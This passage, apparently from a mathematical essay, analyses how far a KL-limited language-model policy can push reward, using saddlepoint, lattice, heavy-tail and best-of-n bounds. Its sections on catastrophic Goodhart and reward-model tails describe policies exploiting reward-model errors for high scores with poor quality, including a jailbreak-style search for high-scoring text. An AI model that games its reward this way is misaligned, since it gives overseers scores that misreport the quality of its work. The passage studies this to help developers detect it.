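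Joutard extends the formula to sequences of variables that are not sums of independent terms. The logarithm of Z(λ) must still grow in proportion to some quantity that goes to infinity, but it may also include a constant H, which multiplies the probability by exp(H). Dependent tokens produce such a constant. In the earlier chain that repeats its last state nine times out of ten, with 3 nats spread over 300 tokens, H is about −0.04. This lowers the probability by roughly 4%, a far smaller correction than the one for λσ.

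### Normal rewards

For standard normal rewards, λσ and the threshold both equal √(2Δ), so the correction is

½ · ln(4πΔ) nats,

whatever the response length. The table compares the estimates with the exact rarity, −ln P.

| Δ, nats (the rate alone) | Threshold, standard deviations | Rate plus correction, nats | Exact rarity, nats | Factor by which the rate alone overstates the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
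| 1 | 1.41 | 2.27 | 2.54 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 4.81 | 4.94 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 7.07 | 7.15 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.42 | 12.46 | 11.7 |

At 3 nats, a developer who relied on the rate alone would expect one in 20 responses to reach 2.45, but a batch of 20 contains no such response 87% of the time. The corrected formula accounts for 1.81 of the 1.94 nats that the rate leaves out, and it overstates the probability of reaching 2.45 by 13%.

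The remaining 13% comes entirely from the second step, because a tilted normal distribution is exactly normal. The first term that step neglects is 1/(λσ)², which equals 1/(2Δ) here, so the error is about 5% at 10 nats and 0.5% at 100. It falls below 1% at roughly 50 nats.

The correction never stops growing. At 100 nats it is 3.6 nats, which is more than the running example's whole budget, and the rate alone overstates the probability 36-fold. The rate becomes accurate only in the sense that the correction is a small share of the total, here 3.6 nats out of 100. That is enough for someone who only wants the exponent, but a developer who wants to know how many samples to draw also needs the correction.

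At very small budgets, the corrected formula is worse than no correction. Below 0.08 nats, the correction term ½·ln(4πΔ) is negative, so the formula predicts a probability above the Chernoff bound. At 0.01 nats it gives a probability of 2.8, whereas the true value is 0.44.

### An exponential reward

Normal rewards flatter the method, because the first step costs nothing. Suppose instead that a single response's reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most responses are mediocre and a few are much better. The tilt with mean t is another exponential distribution, which gives

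Δ = t − 1 − ln t and λσ = t − 1.

A 3-nat tilt has a mean reward of 5.75. The base model reaches a threshold t with probability exp(−t), so the exact rarity of reaching it is t nats.

| Δ, nats | Rate plus correction, nats | Exact rarity (and threshold) | Overstatement by the rate alone | Overstatement after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.68 | 3.15 | 8.6 times | 59% |
| 3 | 5.48 | 5.75 | 16 times | 31% |
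| 5 | 7.88 | 8.09 | 22 times | 24% |
| 10 | 13.45 | 13.61 | 37 times | 17% |

The correction still removes most of the error at 3 nats, though what remains is more than twice as large as for normal rewards. It also does not vanish as the threshold rises. The ratio of the corrected estimate to the true probability is

[ t / (t − 1) ] · [ e / √(2π) ].

The first bracket tends to 1, but the second is 1.08 at every threshold. Tilting an exponential distribution only stretches it, so raising the threshold never brings the tilted reward closer to a normal distribution. A normal density with the same mean and standard deviation is always 8% higher than the exponential density at the mean.

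Averaging over many terms would nearly remove this error. A sum of m exponential rewards has a gamma distribution, and the ratio then tends to the exact gamma function at m divided by Stirling's approximation to it, which is 1.008 for m = 10 and 1.0003 for m = 300. *Asymptotic accuracy of the saddlepoint approximation for maximum likelihood estimation* (2020) identifies the same Stirling factor in the saddlepoint approximation to gamma distributions. A response with one indivisible reward has no terms to average over, so an 8% error remains however large the KL budget is.

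An 8% error would matter little in most applications. The more serious problem is that the error's size depends on the shape of the tilted reward, which a developer generally does not know, and the Bahadur–Rao formula gives no indication when 13% has become 31%.

### The saddlepoint refinement

Lugannani and Rice published a better formula in 1980. It belongs to a family called saddlepoint approximations, because the λ with mean reward t is a saddle point of the complex integral that recovers a distribution from its cumulant generating function. The appendix of *Adjusted QMLE for the spatial autoregressive parameter* (2019) writes the formula out for a single random variable. In the notation used here, for thresholds above the mean, it is

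P(R ≥ t) ≈ Q(w) + φ(w) · (1/u − 1/w),

where w = √(2Δ), u = λσ as before, and φ is the standard normal density, so φ(w) = e^−Δ/√(2π).

The first term, Q(w), is the answer for a normal reward with the same Δ. The second adjusts for the difference between the actual reward and that normal one. If the reward is normal, u equals w, so the second term is zero and the formula is exact. For the exponential reward at 3 nats, w is still 2.45 but u is 4.75. The formula gives 0.00323 against a true probability of 0.00319, an error of 1.3%, compared with 31% for the Bahadur–Rao formula. It requires only Δ, λ and σ.

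The gain comes from not assuming that u is large. *Robust and accurate data enrichment statistics via distribution function* (2010) explains that the plain saddlepoint formula for a tail grows without bound as the threshold approaches the mean. Lugannani and Rice changed the variable of integration to take account of this, and their result is usable over the whole range of the variable. (At the mean itself u and w are both zero, so the formula needs its limiting value there.)

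Replacing 1/(u√(2π)) with the full normal factor exp(u²/2)·Q(u) is a smaller fix. It makes the normal case exact, but for the exponential reward at 3 nats it reduces the error only from 31% to 26%, because it still approximates the tilted reward as normal.

The evidence that the Lugannani–Rice formula is accurate for a single variable is more empirical than theoretical. Kato, Sekine and Yoshikawa (2013), in *Order Estimates for the Exact Lugannani–Rice Expansion*, point out that the formula is strictly a result about n going to infinity, yet financial engineers widely apply it to one random variable. To justify that use, they take a family of variables that approaches a normal one as a parameter ε goes to zero, and estimate the size of the error in terms of ε. The small quantity can therefore be the distance from a normal distribution, and no sum of variables is needed.

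Evidence from applications fits this. *Pathwise Derivatives Beyond the Reparameterization Trick* (2018) uses the formula for single gamma, beta and Dirichlet variables, in the regions where their densities are roughly normal, and reports high accuracy. *SINR Outage Evaluation in Cellular Networks* (2017) calls the formula extremely robust near normality but warns that, for highly skewed or heavy-tailed variables, the result can be negative or greater than 1. I therefore expect the formula to work well on reward-model scores whose histogram for one prompt looks like a single hump, but I would not trust it on scores with two separate clusters.

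For the exponential reward, the formula's error grows slowly farther into the tail, from 0.6% at 1 nat to 1.3% at 3 nats and 2.5% at 10, and approaches the same 8% ceiling as before. *Saddlepoint approximation for moment generating functions of truncated random variables* similarly finds that the relative error of approximations built on Lugannani–Rice stays bounded in the tails.

A further term can remove even the 8%. Anade, Gorce and colleagues (2020), in *An Upper Bound on the Error Induced by Saddlepoint Approximations*, give the next correction to the saddlepoint density of a sum of n terms as

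(1/n) · [ K₄/(8K₂²) − 5K₃²/(24K₂³) ],

where K₂, K₃ and K₄ are the second, third and fourth derivatives of one term's cumulant generating function at the chosen λ. For an exponential variable the bracket is −1/12 at every threshold. With n = 1 this lowers the density by 8.3%, when the exact reduction is 7.8%. A series in powers of 1/n is thus already accurate at n = 1, though only because the coefficient is small, and nothing guarantees this for other distributions.

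### Rewards in whole points

If the reward only takes values on a regular grid, such as whole points, the bell curve in the derivation becomes a row of spikes. Probabilists call this the lattice case, and Joutard credits Blackwell and Hodges with treating it in 1959. Under the tilt, each grid value near the mean has probability of about 1/(σ√(2π)). When the threshold is itself a grid value and the step is 1, the weights on successive values are 1, exp(−λ), exp(−2λ) and so on. Adding them gives

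P(R ≥ t) ≈ e^−Δ / ( (1 − e^−λ) · σ√(2π) ).

For small λ the factor 1 − e^−λ is close to λ, and the two versions agree.

In the earlier example, each token of a 300-token response earns a point with probability 1/20, and we want the probability that the response earns at least 25 points. The tilted distribution with a mean of exactly 25 points has a KL divergence of 2.95 nats from the original, with tilt parameter λ = 0.547 and standard deviation σ = 4.79.

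| Estimate | Probability of 25 or more points |
|---|---|
| Rate alone | 0.0524 |
| Bahadur–Rao, ignoring the grid | 0.0080 |
| Bahadur–Rao, lattice version | 0.0104 |
| Exact | 0.0093 |

The lattice version is 11% too high and the continuous version 14% too low. Both are much closer than the rate alone, which overstates the probability more than fivefold.

A grid also makes the probability jump as responses get longer. Balsubramani notes that the lattice constant oscillates with the number of draws unless the threshold always falls at the same position relative to the grid. Here the threshold is one point per 12 tokens. At 300 tokens that is exactly 25 points, but at 301 tokens it is 25.08, so a response needs 26. Adding one token lowers the exact probability from 0.93% to 0.52%, although the change is negligible when expressed per token. This drop comes from the grid and should not be attributed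 to learning.

Pass/fail rewards are the exception: the rate for a guaranteed pass is exact and needs no prefactor.

### Errors with explicit constants

All the formulas so far carry an unspecified error that shrinks as something grows. Some authors have replaced it with a number that holds at a given length. Anade and colleagues do this for sums of independent, identically distributed terms. They write the probability as an average under the tilt, exactly as above, and replace the tilted total by a normal variable. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of a finite sum can be from normal, then bounds the error. Their saddlepoint estimate of P(R ≥ t), which keeps the full factor exp(u²/2)·Q(u), is off by at most

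e^−Δ · min{ 1, (0.671/√n) · (ρ + 0.415) },

where ρ is the average cubed distance of one tilted term from its mean, divided by the cube of its standard deviation. (They give the constant as 0.33554 and multiply by 2.)

For the 300-token points example, the estimate is 0.0071 and the bound on its error is also 0.0071, so the probability of 25 or more points must lie between 0.0001 and 0.0142. The upper end improves on the Chernoff bound of 0.0524 by nearly a factor of four, but the lower end is almost useless.

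At a fixed budget, the guarantee tightens very slowly as the response gets longer. With normal token scores and 3 nats for the whole response, it takes about 8,800 tokens for the guaranteed error to fall below 10% of the probability, although the actual error is zero. The guarantee is never useful for one indivisible reward. Anade and colleagues state their result for at least two terms, and if we set n = 1 anyway, ρ is at least 1 for every distribution, so the error bound is at least 0.95·e^−Δ. This is far larger than the estimate, which is 0.14·e^−Δ for a normal reward at 3 nats.

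*Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling* (2024) proves a finite-sample bound on the relative error of the Lugannani–Rice formula for independent terms that may have different distributions, which is closer to the situation of tokens at different positions in a response. The bound requires that each term's higher moments not grow too fast compared with its variance. It gets larger as those moments grow faster and as the threshold moves deeper into the tail. It would be large for a response in which two or three tokens carry most of the variance, because of the higher moments.

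*Approximation of Partial Sums of Arbitrary I.I.D. Random Variables* (Hahn and Klass, 1997) bounds the tail probability of a sum of n i.i.d. variables for every distribution and every n, including n = 1. When the sum is high, either at least one term exceeds a cut-off, or every term stays below it and an exponential bound applies. Hahn and Klass choose the cut-off so that the probability of the first case equals the exponential bound on the second. If F is this common value, the tail probability lies between C·F² and 2F, where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution.

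The lower bound contains a square because it has to hold in general. If F is exp(−5), the true rarity could be anywhere from about 4.3 nats to 10 nats plus a constant, and Hahn and Klass give examples showing that neither side can be improved in general. With a single term, the probability lies within the much narrower range of F to 2F. But F is then itself the probability that the reward exceeds a higher cut-off, so a developer who could calculate it would already know the tail of the reward distribution and would not need the bound.

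### A shared factor changes the prefactor

Tokens in one response share a subject, a style and often a plan, and a hidden factor like these can change the prefactor without changing the rate. *Sharp Large Deviations and Gibbs Conditioning for Threshold Models* (Deng, Vidyashankar and Collamore, 2025) calculates this effect in credit risk, for a portfolio of n loans whose defaults are independent given the state of the economy. If that state has a worst possible value, the probability of a large loss has a prefactor of order n^(−3/2) instead of the usual n^(−1/2).

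The extra factor of 1/n arises because only states of the economy within about 1/n of the worst contribute to the loss probability, and the chance of being that close is of order 1/n. Each state has its own exponent, which is smallest in the worst state and rises in proportion to n times the distance from it. When the state of the economy cannot vary, the usual prefactor returns. Deng and colleagues emphasise that this effect of dependence disappears on the logarithmic scale, which is the scale of a large-deviation principle.

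Suppose a response's subject played the same role, with some subjects allowing higher token scores than others, up to a best case. At 300 tokens, the two prefactors would differ by a factor of 300, ignoring the constants in front. That is 5.7 nats, nearly twice the running example's budget. The theorem holds the average loss per loan fixed as n grows, so it does not directly cover a budget of 3 nats per response. Still, it is a good reason not to apply the ordinary Bahadur–Rao correction to a language model when only the rate function is known, because the correction assumes a dependence structure that cannot be inferred from the rate function.

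### Block codes of a few hundred symbols

Information theorists faced the same problem with noisy channels. Shannon's capacity is the largest number of nats per symbol that a sender can transmit reliably as the block length goes to infinity. Engineers use blocks of a few hundred or a few thousand symbols, about the length of a language model's response, and care about error probabilities that are not vanishingly small.

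In *The Log-Volume of Optimal Codes for Memoryless Channels*, Moulin (2013) distinguishes "weak" large-deviation analysis, which finds only the exponent, from "strong" analysis, which also finds the ½·ln n term and the constant after it. Polyanskiy and colleagues had written that the large-deviations approach inherently misses subexponential behaviour. Moulin replies in a footnote that this is true only of weak analysis.

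His result is for the largest number M of messages that a block of n symbols can carry with error probability ε:

ln M = nC − √(nV) · Q⁻¹(ε) + ½ · ln n + a bounded term.

C is the capacity, V measures how much the information per symbol fluctuates, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For 500 uses of a channel that flips each bit with probability 0.15, with a permitted error probability of 1 in 100,000, the first three terms are 135.2, −59.1 and 3.1 nats. Moulin's upper and lower limits on the bounded term typically differ by 1 to 3 nats, and by exactly 1 for one class of symmetric channels.

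An uncertainty of 1 to 3 nats is a success for a code that carries about 79 nats, and the paper's title describes the result as accurate "Within A Few Nats". The developer in the running example has a total budget of a few nats, so the same absolute accuracy would be useless there.

*The Saddlepoint Approximation*, by Scarlett, Martinez and Guillén i Fàbregas, compares several approximations to the rate at which random codes reach the same error probability on this channel, at block lengths from 100 to 800. It uses a standard bound as the reference. The error exponent alone and the normal approximation were both inaccurate, although adding ½·ln n improved the normal approximation. Roughly speaking, the exponent suits low rates and the normal approximation suits rates near capacity. A saddlepoint approximation was accurate at all rates and took about as much computation as the exponent. The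 version with an explicit prefactor was also accurate except near one critical rate, where it diverged, much as the Bahadur–Rao formula diverges when λσ approaches zero.

*Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024), an expository note, gives a smaller example. A statistician tosses a coin n = 50 times to decide whether it lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.25. If the probability of one kind of error must be at most 0.00137, the lowest achievable probability of the other kind is 0.014. The exponent alone gives 0.324, 23 times too high. Adding a term proportional to ln n gives 0.019.

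The note also proves upper and lower bounds on the error with explicit constants. The lower bound applies only above a minimum sample size, which is at least 29 for any pair of distributions and usually more. Fifty tosses may be enough for such a bound to apply, but one response to one prompt is a single observation of its reward, which is below the minimum.

These corrections were so effective in coding because engineers knew the exact probability law of each symbol, which let them calculate λ, σ and the grid spacing, and because they needed answers at error probabilities too small to measure conveniently by counting. A developer at 3 nats doesn't know the exact reward distribution, but can estimate the probability by sampling. With normal rewards, 14,000 draws from the base model would include about 100 above the threshold, enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%, which is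 slightly better than the Bahadur–Rao formula. At 30 nats, seeing even one such response would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ draws. The formula's error for normal rewards is below 2% at that budget, but the developer would have to obtain λ and σ from a part of the reward distribution that ordinary sampling never reaches.

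## Rare response types, heavy tails and reward ceilings

The corrections in the previous section work best when the reward distribution has a single peak, a thin upper tail and no ceiling near the scores the policy reaches. If any of these conditions fails, the rate function can be misleading in a way that no prefactor can correct.

### Rare response types

A base model often makes one early choice that governs the rest of the response, such as whether to answer directly or work step by step. Suppose it chooses between two strategies, picks the rarer one with probability ε, and then writes m tokens. The probability that it picks the rarer strategy and gets a given average reward is ε times a factor that shrinks exponentially in m. Because ε is constant in m, it has no effect on the rate function. The whole model's rate function at each average reward is therefore the lower of the two strategies'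 rate functions, however small ε is.

For one response it is not free. A policy that uses the strategy with probability w spends at least

w · ln(w/ε) + (1 − w) · ln[ (1 − w)/(1 − ε) ] nats.

| Probability of the type under the base model | Nats to adopt it fully | Largest share of responses at 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3.00 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 | 40% |
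| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 26% |

In the earlier example, each token of a 300-token response earns a point with probability 1/20. If 1% of responses instead follow a better plan, under which each token earns a point with probability 1/10, the limit theorem overstates the achievable reward. It gives 43.5 points at 0.01 nats per token, because in the limit every response follows the better plan and the whole budget is left to improve it. The exact 3-nat tilt averages 30.6 points. Under this tilt, 57% of responses follow the better plan and average about 39 points, while the other 43% average about 20.

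The large-deviation limit overestimates the reward, and the error fades only if the KL budget grows with response length. At 3,000 tokens and 30 nats, the limit predicts 435 points, while the exact tilt gives about 424. If the budget stays at 3 nats, the error persists however long the responses get. The probability the tilt assigns to the better plan tends to 77%, and the reward distribution keeps two peaks instead of approaching a bell curve.

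Balsubramani studies a related case, in which an unusual event can happen in several separate ways. As the number of draws grows, the ways with the lowest rate account for nearly all of the event's probability, and their prefactors determine each one's share. In one of his examples, draws come from three letters with probabilities of about 0.5, 0.26 and 0.24. The event occurs if the first letter fills at least three quarters of the sample or the second fills at least half. Both ways have a rate of 0.131 nats per draw, yet the first receives 52.9% of the probability in the limit, and exact enumeration gives similar figures for 12 to 768 draws. If the first way also required a strategy that the base model picks one time in a hundred, the two rates would still be equal, but the first way's share would drop to about 1%.

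If a rare outcome can occur in two ways, the one with the higher rate has a share of the probability that shrinks exponentially with response length, but for a single response the exponent can be small. At 300 tokens, a difference of 0.003 nats per token adds up to 0.9 nats, so the higher-rate way still has 29% of the probability.

Balsubramani also gives an exact formula for the dependence between draws when an event splits into pieces with weights w_j:

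dependence = Σ w_j · (dependence within piece j) + n · JS − H(w).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the pieces' distributions for one draw, and H(w) is the entropy of the weights. For the policy that mixes the two plans, the same decomposition gives roughly 1.7 − 0.7, or about 1 nat. A policy with the same average token frequencies but independent tokens would have a KL lower by this amount, and its scores would cluster near 31 points, between the two humps.

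There is some evidence that trained models shift between types in this way. Wang and colleagues, for example, measured a jump in one favoured opening. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots histograms of reward scores for a small Llama model's partial solutions to competition problems. Several of the histograms have more than one peak, as distinct response types would produce, but the paper does not sort the responses by strategy.

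A developer can look for rare types by sorting base-model responses by strategy and comparing how often each strategy appears with how often it appears under the optimised policy. The base-model sample needs to be large enough to include rare types. With 30 responses, there is a 74% chance of seeing no examples of a type that makes up 1% of the model's output. Samples from the optimised policy are a poor substitute for base-model samples. When Balsubramani estimated the probability of an event with four symmetric modes using a sampler tilted towards one of them, the estimate settled at a quarter of the true value, with a small reported error.

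### Heavy tails

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. The normalising constant Z(λ) is then infinite for every positive λ, so the exponential tilt does not exist. Cramér's rate function is zero at every value above the mean, which means that a policy can reach any mean reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

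Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this with an explicit construction. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t, and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. The mean reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln[ c / (t · P(R > t)) ],

and it tends to zero as t grows, because −ln P(R > t) grows more slowly than t. A language model can in principle represent any distribution over responses, so some policy achieves this.

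Suppose the reward is true quality plus an error. If true quality has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, a policy very close to the base model can have arbitrarily high reward but cannot have much better quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as the KL penalty goes to zero.

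The construction already works at a small finite budget. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds x with probability x⁻² for x above 1, so its mean reward is 2. Moving 1% of the probability beyond 1,480 requires a KL divergence of 0.09 nats and raises the mean by nearly 30. Any tail with the same probability beyond 1,480 would give a gain of almost 15 or more. If true quality is normally distributed, 0.09 nats can raise its mean by at most 0.42 standard deviations, and here only 1% of responses have changed.

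With 3 nats, the same 1% could move beyond a reward of about 10⁶⁶. The base model would produce such a reward with probability 10⁻¹³³, less than that of one typical 300-token response at one nat of entropy per token. The theorem still holds for the idealised distribution, but no language model has responses that follow it that far. Even the reward of 1,480 has a rarity of 14.6 nats, so a developer would need about two million samples to see one. A rate of zero therefore makes extreme rewards look far easier to reach than they are.

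Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution over finitely many responses cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because it is bounded. They treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. I find this reasonable, because a policy can still gain a lot from rare high-reward responses when rewards have a ceiling. If the rewards in the example are capped at 100, one response in 10,000 reaches the cap. A 3-nat policy can produce responses of this rare type 40% of the time, for a mean reward of about 41, whereas a normal fit with the right mean and variance predicts 8. For heavy-tailed rewards, the rate function therefore overestimates the mean reward a policy can achieve, while a normal fit underestimates it.

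Best-of-n is much less exposed because it cannot multiply the probability of any response by more than n. With the capped rewards, best-of-54 also uses about 3 nats of KL, but its mean reward is only 12.5. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the reward tail shrinks like exp(−x^θ), the mean reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). This result covers heavy tails with θ below 1, and the paper concludes from it that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. The result does not cover a tail like x⁻², for which the mean grows like √n.

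The theorem also doesn't establish which policy training would produce. Kwa and colleagues point out that the policies they construct are only one of many families with high reward. They suspect that quality would still be poor with KL divergence capped, because making the errors more extreme raises the reward more than improving the responses does. Their argument is informal, however, and concerns a toy model. At 3 nats, a policy could also raise normally distributed quality by up to 2.45 standard deviations.

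### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 Llama 7B-chat outputs of up to 133 tokens, Starling's scores were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

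A sample of 16,000 shows little beyond a rarity of about 9.7 nats, so they also searched for high-scoring text with a method normally used to find jailbreaks. The best input had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, or 10 nats per token. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base model, and they put the gain in mean reward at about 0.026. (The subtraction as printed gives 0.019. The larger figure is right if the base model's average score was −0.33, not 0.33.)

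A simple calculation shows how far this is from a problem at 3 nats. Suppose rewards are otherwise normal and λ is 2.45. An odd response with a rarity of ρ nats gets as much probability as all the others together only if its reward is

(ρ + 3) / 2.45

standard deviations above the mean. For a rarity of 14.6 nats that is 7.2 standard deviations, which a broken reward model might conceivably produce. For the input that the search found, it is 548.

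Later measurements also mostly indicate light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* finds that the top 20% of scores from a Skywork reward model closely follow a normal tail, even when the rest of the distribution is skewed. The top 20% starts at a rarity of 1.6 nats, so it covers most of what a 3-nat policy produces. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns of false positives from the usual method, which fits one shape parameter that is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for bounded ones.

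A light tail in the scores does not guarantee good responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the harm from optimising a measure to the tail of its error. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of quality and constructs a case in which a lighter tail makes quality fall faster. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the error has variance 4 when quality is within one standard deviation of its mean, and is zero otherwise. They state that average quality returns to 0 as the score threshold rises. By my calculation it tends to 1, but either way it stays bounded even though quality has no limit. At a 3-nat truncation, average quality is about 0.34, compared with 2.06 for a score with no error.

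Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found this kind of dependence in real scores. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often varied more. If both groups' scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, and the incorrect group has the larger spread, then accuracy under best-of-n goes to zero as n grows. The incorrect group's best score catches up at roughly

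n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ].

If the means are one unit apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, n* is about 23, which corresponds to a budget of 2.2 nats. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. The limit is the same in both cases, but in the second, a developer at 3 nats still benefits from more samples.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two issues when true quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. As the score rises, the expected quality of a response with that score tends to the maximum if errors are normal, and back to the base model's average if they are heavy-tailed. For Laplace errors of scale b, it tends to the mean quality under an exponential tilt with λ = 1/b. For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the gap between expected quality and the base model's average shrinks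 as n^(−1/ν). At n = 54, or about 3 nats, this factor is 0.20 for ν = 2.5 but 0.88 for ν = 30, so errors with ν = 30 are hard to distinguish from normal ones at that budget.

They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the average response. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at best-of-32. With Starling-7B, accuracy fell from the first extra sample, by 16.5 points in total. Best-of-32 uses at most 2.5 nats, so these drops came from the top few per cent of scores, where the asymptotic shape of the tail has little influence.

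They also prove that a defect confined to the top fraction d of scores can change best-of-n's average quality by at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ of the quality range. For a defect in the top 0.1%, this limit is 5% at n = 54. Good results at n = 54 are therefore almost no evidence of good results at n = 5,000.

To check for a heavy tail, a developer can plot the logarithm of the fraction of responses above each score. The curve bends downwards for a normal reward, is straight for an exponential one and flattens out if the tail is heavy. On the policy's side, the sign is that a few responses supply most of the gain. In the 0.09-nat example, removing the top 1% of responses would remove all of it. (How well a finite sample can estimate a tail is a matter for the next section.)

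### Ceilings and ties

The gain of √(2Δ) standard deviations for normal rewards rises without limit as the budget grows. If the reward has a maximum r_max, this formula reaches it at

Δ = (r_max − μ)² / (2σ²),

where μ and σ are the base model's mean and standard deviation, and beyond that it promises a reward that no response attains. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 this happens at 1.5 nats.

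| Budget, nats | Best mean score, normal fit | Best mean score, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.98 |

General bounds based on KL divergence have the same weakness. Aminian and colleagues show that the mean of such scores is at most 0.5 + √(KL/2). This bound holds at every budget, but above 0.5 nats it exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the mean.

Near a ceiling, the threshold that truncation reaches depends on how much probability the base model puts close to the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes that the gap between a score and its ceiling of 1 is below u with probability of about u^(1/κ), and estimates κ separately for each prompt. Truncation at Δ nats then puts the threshold at a gap of exp(−κΔ). At 3 nats, the gap is 0.05 if scores are evenly spread (κ = 1) and 0.22 if high scores are scarcer (κ = 1/2). A developer with a bounded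 score would do better to fit this distribution than a normal distribution.

A normal fit can also underestimate the achievable reward. For a pass/fail reward that the base model earns 5% of the time, the fit predicts a pass rate of 58% at a KL budget of 3 nats, but the best policy at that budget passes every time. The fit is too low because passes are rare and all of the possible improvement comes from one large step, from fail to pass.

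Large steps also occur when many responses tie. Suppose a judge grades responses from 1 to 5, and the base model's grades are distributed as follows:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 10% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 10% |

The grades have a mean of 3.05 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so a normal fit predicts an average grade of 5.8 at 3 nats. But the top grade is 5, and a tenth of the original responses get it, so a policy can score 5 every time at a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The rest of the budget cannot raise the grade. Best-of-54 with random tie-breaking has a KL divergence of 2.28 nats, although the standard formula gives 3.01.

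Optimisation beyond that point can only change which of the top-graded responses the policy produces. If 70% of the responses graded 5 are actually good, best-of-n settles at 70% good responses however large n becomes. Training may also make the policy less varied without improving its grades. Dymetman shows that when two policies are compared on penalised reward, λ multiplies the difference in their pass rates but not the difference in their KL divergence from the base model. A policy that passes 99.9% of the time at 100 nats by repeating a few memorised answers therefore scores higher than one that passes 99% of the time at 3 nats once λ exceeds about 10,800, which means a penalty coefficient below 0.0001.

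Ceilings and ties are the easiest of these problems to detect. Before training, a developer can measure the fraction f of base-model responses that share the top score. Raising the KL budget above −ln f nats cannot improve the score further. During training, a developer can check whether the KL divergence keeps growing after the reward stops rising.

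## Bounds and estimates that need no limit

Some inequalities hold for a single response at any KL budget. They are often loose, but when the budget is a few nats, a developer can also sample the base model and measure most of the bounded quantities directly.

### The largest gain a budget allows

By the Gibbs variational principle, every policy q and every λ > 0 satisfy

λ·E_q[r] − D(q‖p) ≤ ln Z(λ).

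This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Let μ be the base model's mean reward, and let q spend at most Δ nats. Subtracting λμ from both sides and dividing by λ gives

E_q[r] − μ ≤ Δ/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_p[ exp(λ(r − μ)) ].

A reward is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if the last expectation is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, as it is for a normal reward with standard deviation σ. The right side is then at most Δ/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2Δ)/σ. The result is

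E_q[r] − μ ≤ σ·√(2Δ).

Mroueh and Nitsure stress that a better training algorithm cannot exceed this upper bound, because the bound depends only on the base model's rewards. When those rewards are normally distributed, the tilt reaches the bound exactly.

The constant σ can be much larger than the standard deviation, which is why the normal fit was too low for pass/fail rewards. If the base model passes 5% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.22 but the smallest valid σ is 0.39. With that σ, the upper bound on the pass rate at 3 nats is 101%, which is valid but uninformative. At 2.65 nats the bound is 95%, and the tilted model reaches that pass rate.

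An exponential reward is not sub-Gaussian for any σ. Mroueh and Nitsure cover such cases with a sub-gamma condition, which adds a term cΔ to the ceiling, where c is a scale parameter. For an exponential reward with mean 1, both σ and c are 1. At 3 nats, the ceiling on the gain is therefore 5.45, and the tilt achieves 4.75.

With heavier tails, no ceiling based on KL exists. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* replaces KL with Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in probability more severely. The simplest case follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the gain is at most s·√χ², where s is the ordinary standard deviation and

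χ² = E_p[ (q/p)² ] − 1.

For best-of-n, Mroueh and Nitsure show that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Best-of-54 therefore gains at most 5.1 standard deviations for any reward with finite variance.

### Best-of-n and measured reward curves

For best-of-n with a sub-Gaussian reward, Mroueh and Nitsure put the KL formula into the ceiling:

gain ≤ σ·√( 2·(ln n − (n − 1)/n) ).

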